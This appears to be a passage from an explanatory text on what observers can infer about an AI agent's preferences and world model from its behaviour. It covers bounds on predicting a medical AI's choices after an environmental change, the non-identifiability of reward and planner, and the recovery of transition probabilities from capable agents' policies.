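In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make patients healthy. A variable Z records each patient's blood pressure, and Z = 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment 1 makes all of the patients with Z = 1 healthy, and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy. The AI will now also treat people who take a second drug, which always sets Z to 1. Which treatment will it prefer for them?

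For the 40% who had Z = 1 already, the observer knows what each treatment does. For the other 60%, the data contain nothing about how they would respond with Z set to 1, so the AI might believe that all of them would become healthy or that none would. Its estimate for treatment 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and its estimate for treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The preference gap, which is the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, therefore lies between

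0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Since the gap can be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well, one favouring treatment 1 by 0.6 and the other favouring treatment 0 by 0.4.

The observer could make the prediction if the new situation had been more common in the original data. Suppose 90% of patients had Z = 1, with the same response to each treatment as before. The estimates would then be at least 0.9 for treatment 1 and at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 for treatment 0, so the AI would have to prefer treatment 1. In this example, the observer can make a definite prediction once more than two thirds of patients have Z = 1.

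Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. The table gives the lower bound their method can establish on each treatment's advantage over the other. A value above zero would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the data are no help.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold and the drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
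| The AI's model is only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| There is no drug, but Z = 1 for 90% of the new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The bounds also become tighter if the observer has seen the agent in several environments or knows part of the causal graph. But an observer can never conclude from behaviour of this kind that the AI considers its decisions unfair to a particular group, in the sense that a person would have fared differently as a member of another group.

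These limits apply to an observer who can't try out the new environment. An analyst who can simulate patients taking the second drug, and tell the AI about it, can see which treatment it chooses. The calculation still helps the analyst decide where to probe, because it identifies the new situations in which past behaviour doesn't determine the AI's choice.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

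Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent tries to maximise its utility and is good at it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why such an assumption matters in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

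For an agent that always walks to the reward in a maze, at least three pairs fit:

- It wants the reward and plans perfectly.
- It wants to avoid the reward, but its planner always chooses the worst action for its goal.
- It wants nothing, and its planner is a fixed rule for walking to rewards.

Moving the reward doesn't help, because all three pairs predict that the agent will follow it. The problem therefore remains even if an analyst knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second and third pairs are about as simple as the correct one, or simpler, and that the correct one may be complicated if the agent is irrational in complicated ways, as people are.

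The usual reply is to add assumptions about the planner. If analysts assume the agent is reasonably competent, they can rule out the second pair. Experiments like those with the mouse count against the third, at least when the fixed rule is simple, because a simple rule would not keep adapting as the effects of actions change. A sufficiently elaborate rule could imitate every adaptation, so analysts still need a reason to think such a rule is unlikely.

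If we assume an agent is competent, well-chosen interventions can measure its preferences quite precisely. If it takes a red reward when a green one is equally close, that shows only that it values red more. To measure how much more, the analyst can move the red reward further away, one step at a time. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, and still chooses red when it is three steps further away but not when it is four, it values red between 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 and 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52 times as much as green. More generally, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that researchers can fully determine a reward function only if they know the optimal policy in several environments.

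For many safety purposes, the analyst doesn't need to choose among the three pairs, since they predict the same actions. The difference matters when someone plans to change the agent. Improving the planner would be harmless in an agent that wants the reward, but it would make an agent that wants to avoid the reward do so more effectively.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

If the analyst sets an agent's goals, the agent's choices can reveal how it expects the world to respond. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate world model, which here means the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

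The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. A simplified version for the mouse would offer it two tasks, each starting with a different action. In one, it must slip at most k times in 100 moves, and in the other it must slip more than k times. A capable mouse chooses the task it is more likely to complete. If the analyst raises k step by step, the mouse will switch tasks at around k = 25. The analyst can then infer that the chance of slipping is about 25%, without looking inside the mouse or watching it slip.

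The proof requires that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state completely, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- Every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and its choices are deterministic.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

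If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer sequences of sub-goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the last condition, because they failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, as long as the agents did well on most long goals.

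The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent contains no information about the transition probabilities. Their proof also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses those environments.

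The term "world model" can suggest more than the proof establishes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings, including learned simulators and video generators, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method recovers the actual behaviour of the environment, which a capable agent must have learned approximately. To interpret the result as the agent's own beliefs, the analyst must assume that the agent acts consistently on some model of its own, accurate or not.

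This result is compatible with the limits that Bellot and colleagues found. Richens and colleagues give the agent many goals in one unchanged environment and recover that environment's transition probabilities. Bellot and colleagues ask what the agent will do after the environment changes, which depends on its beliefs about causes. Transition probabilities generally don't determine those beliefs. If two features of the environment always change in the same step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them, so the analyst has to make such an intervention to find out what the agent has learned about the causal relation.
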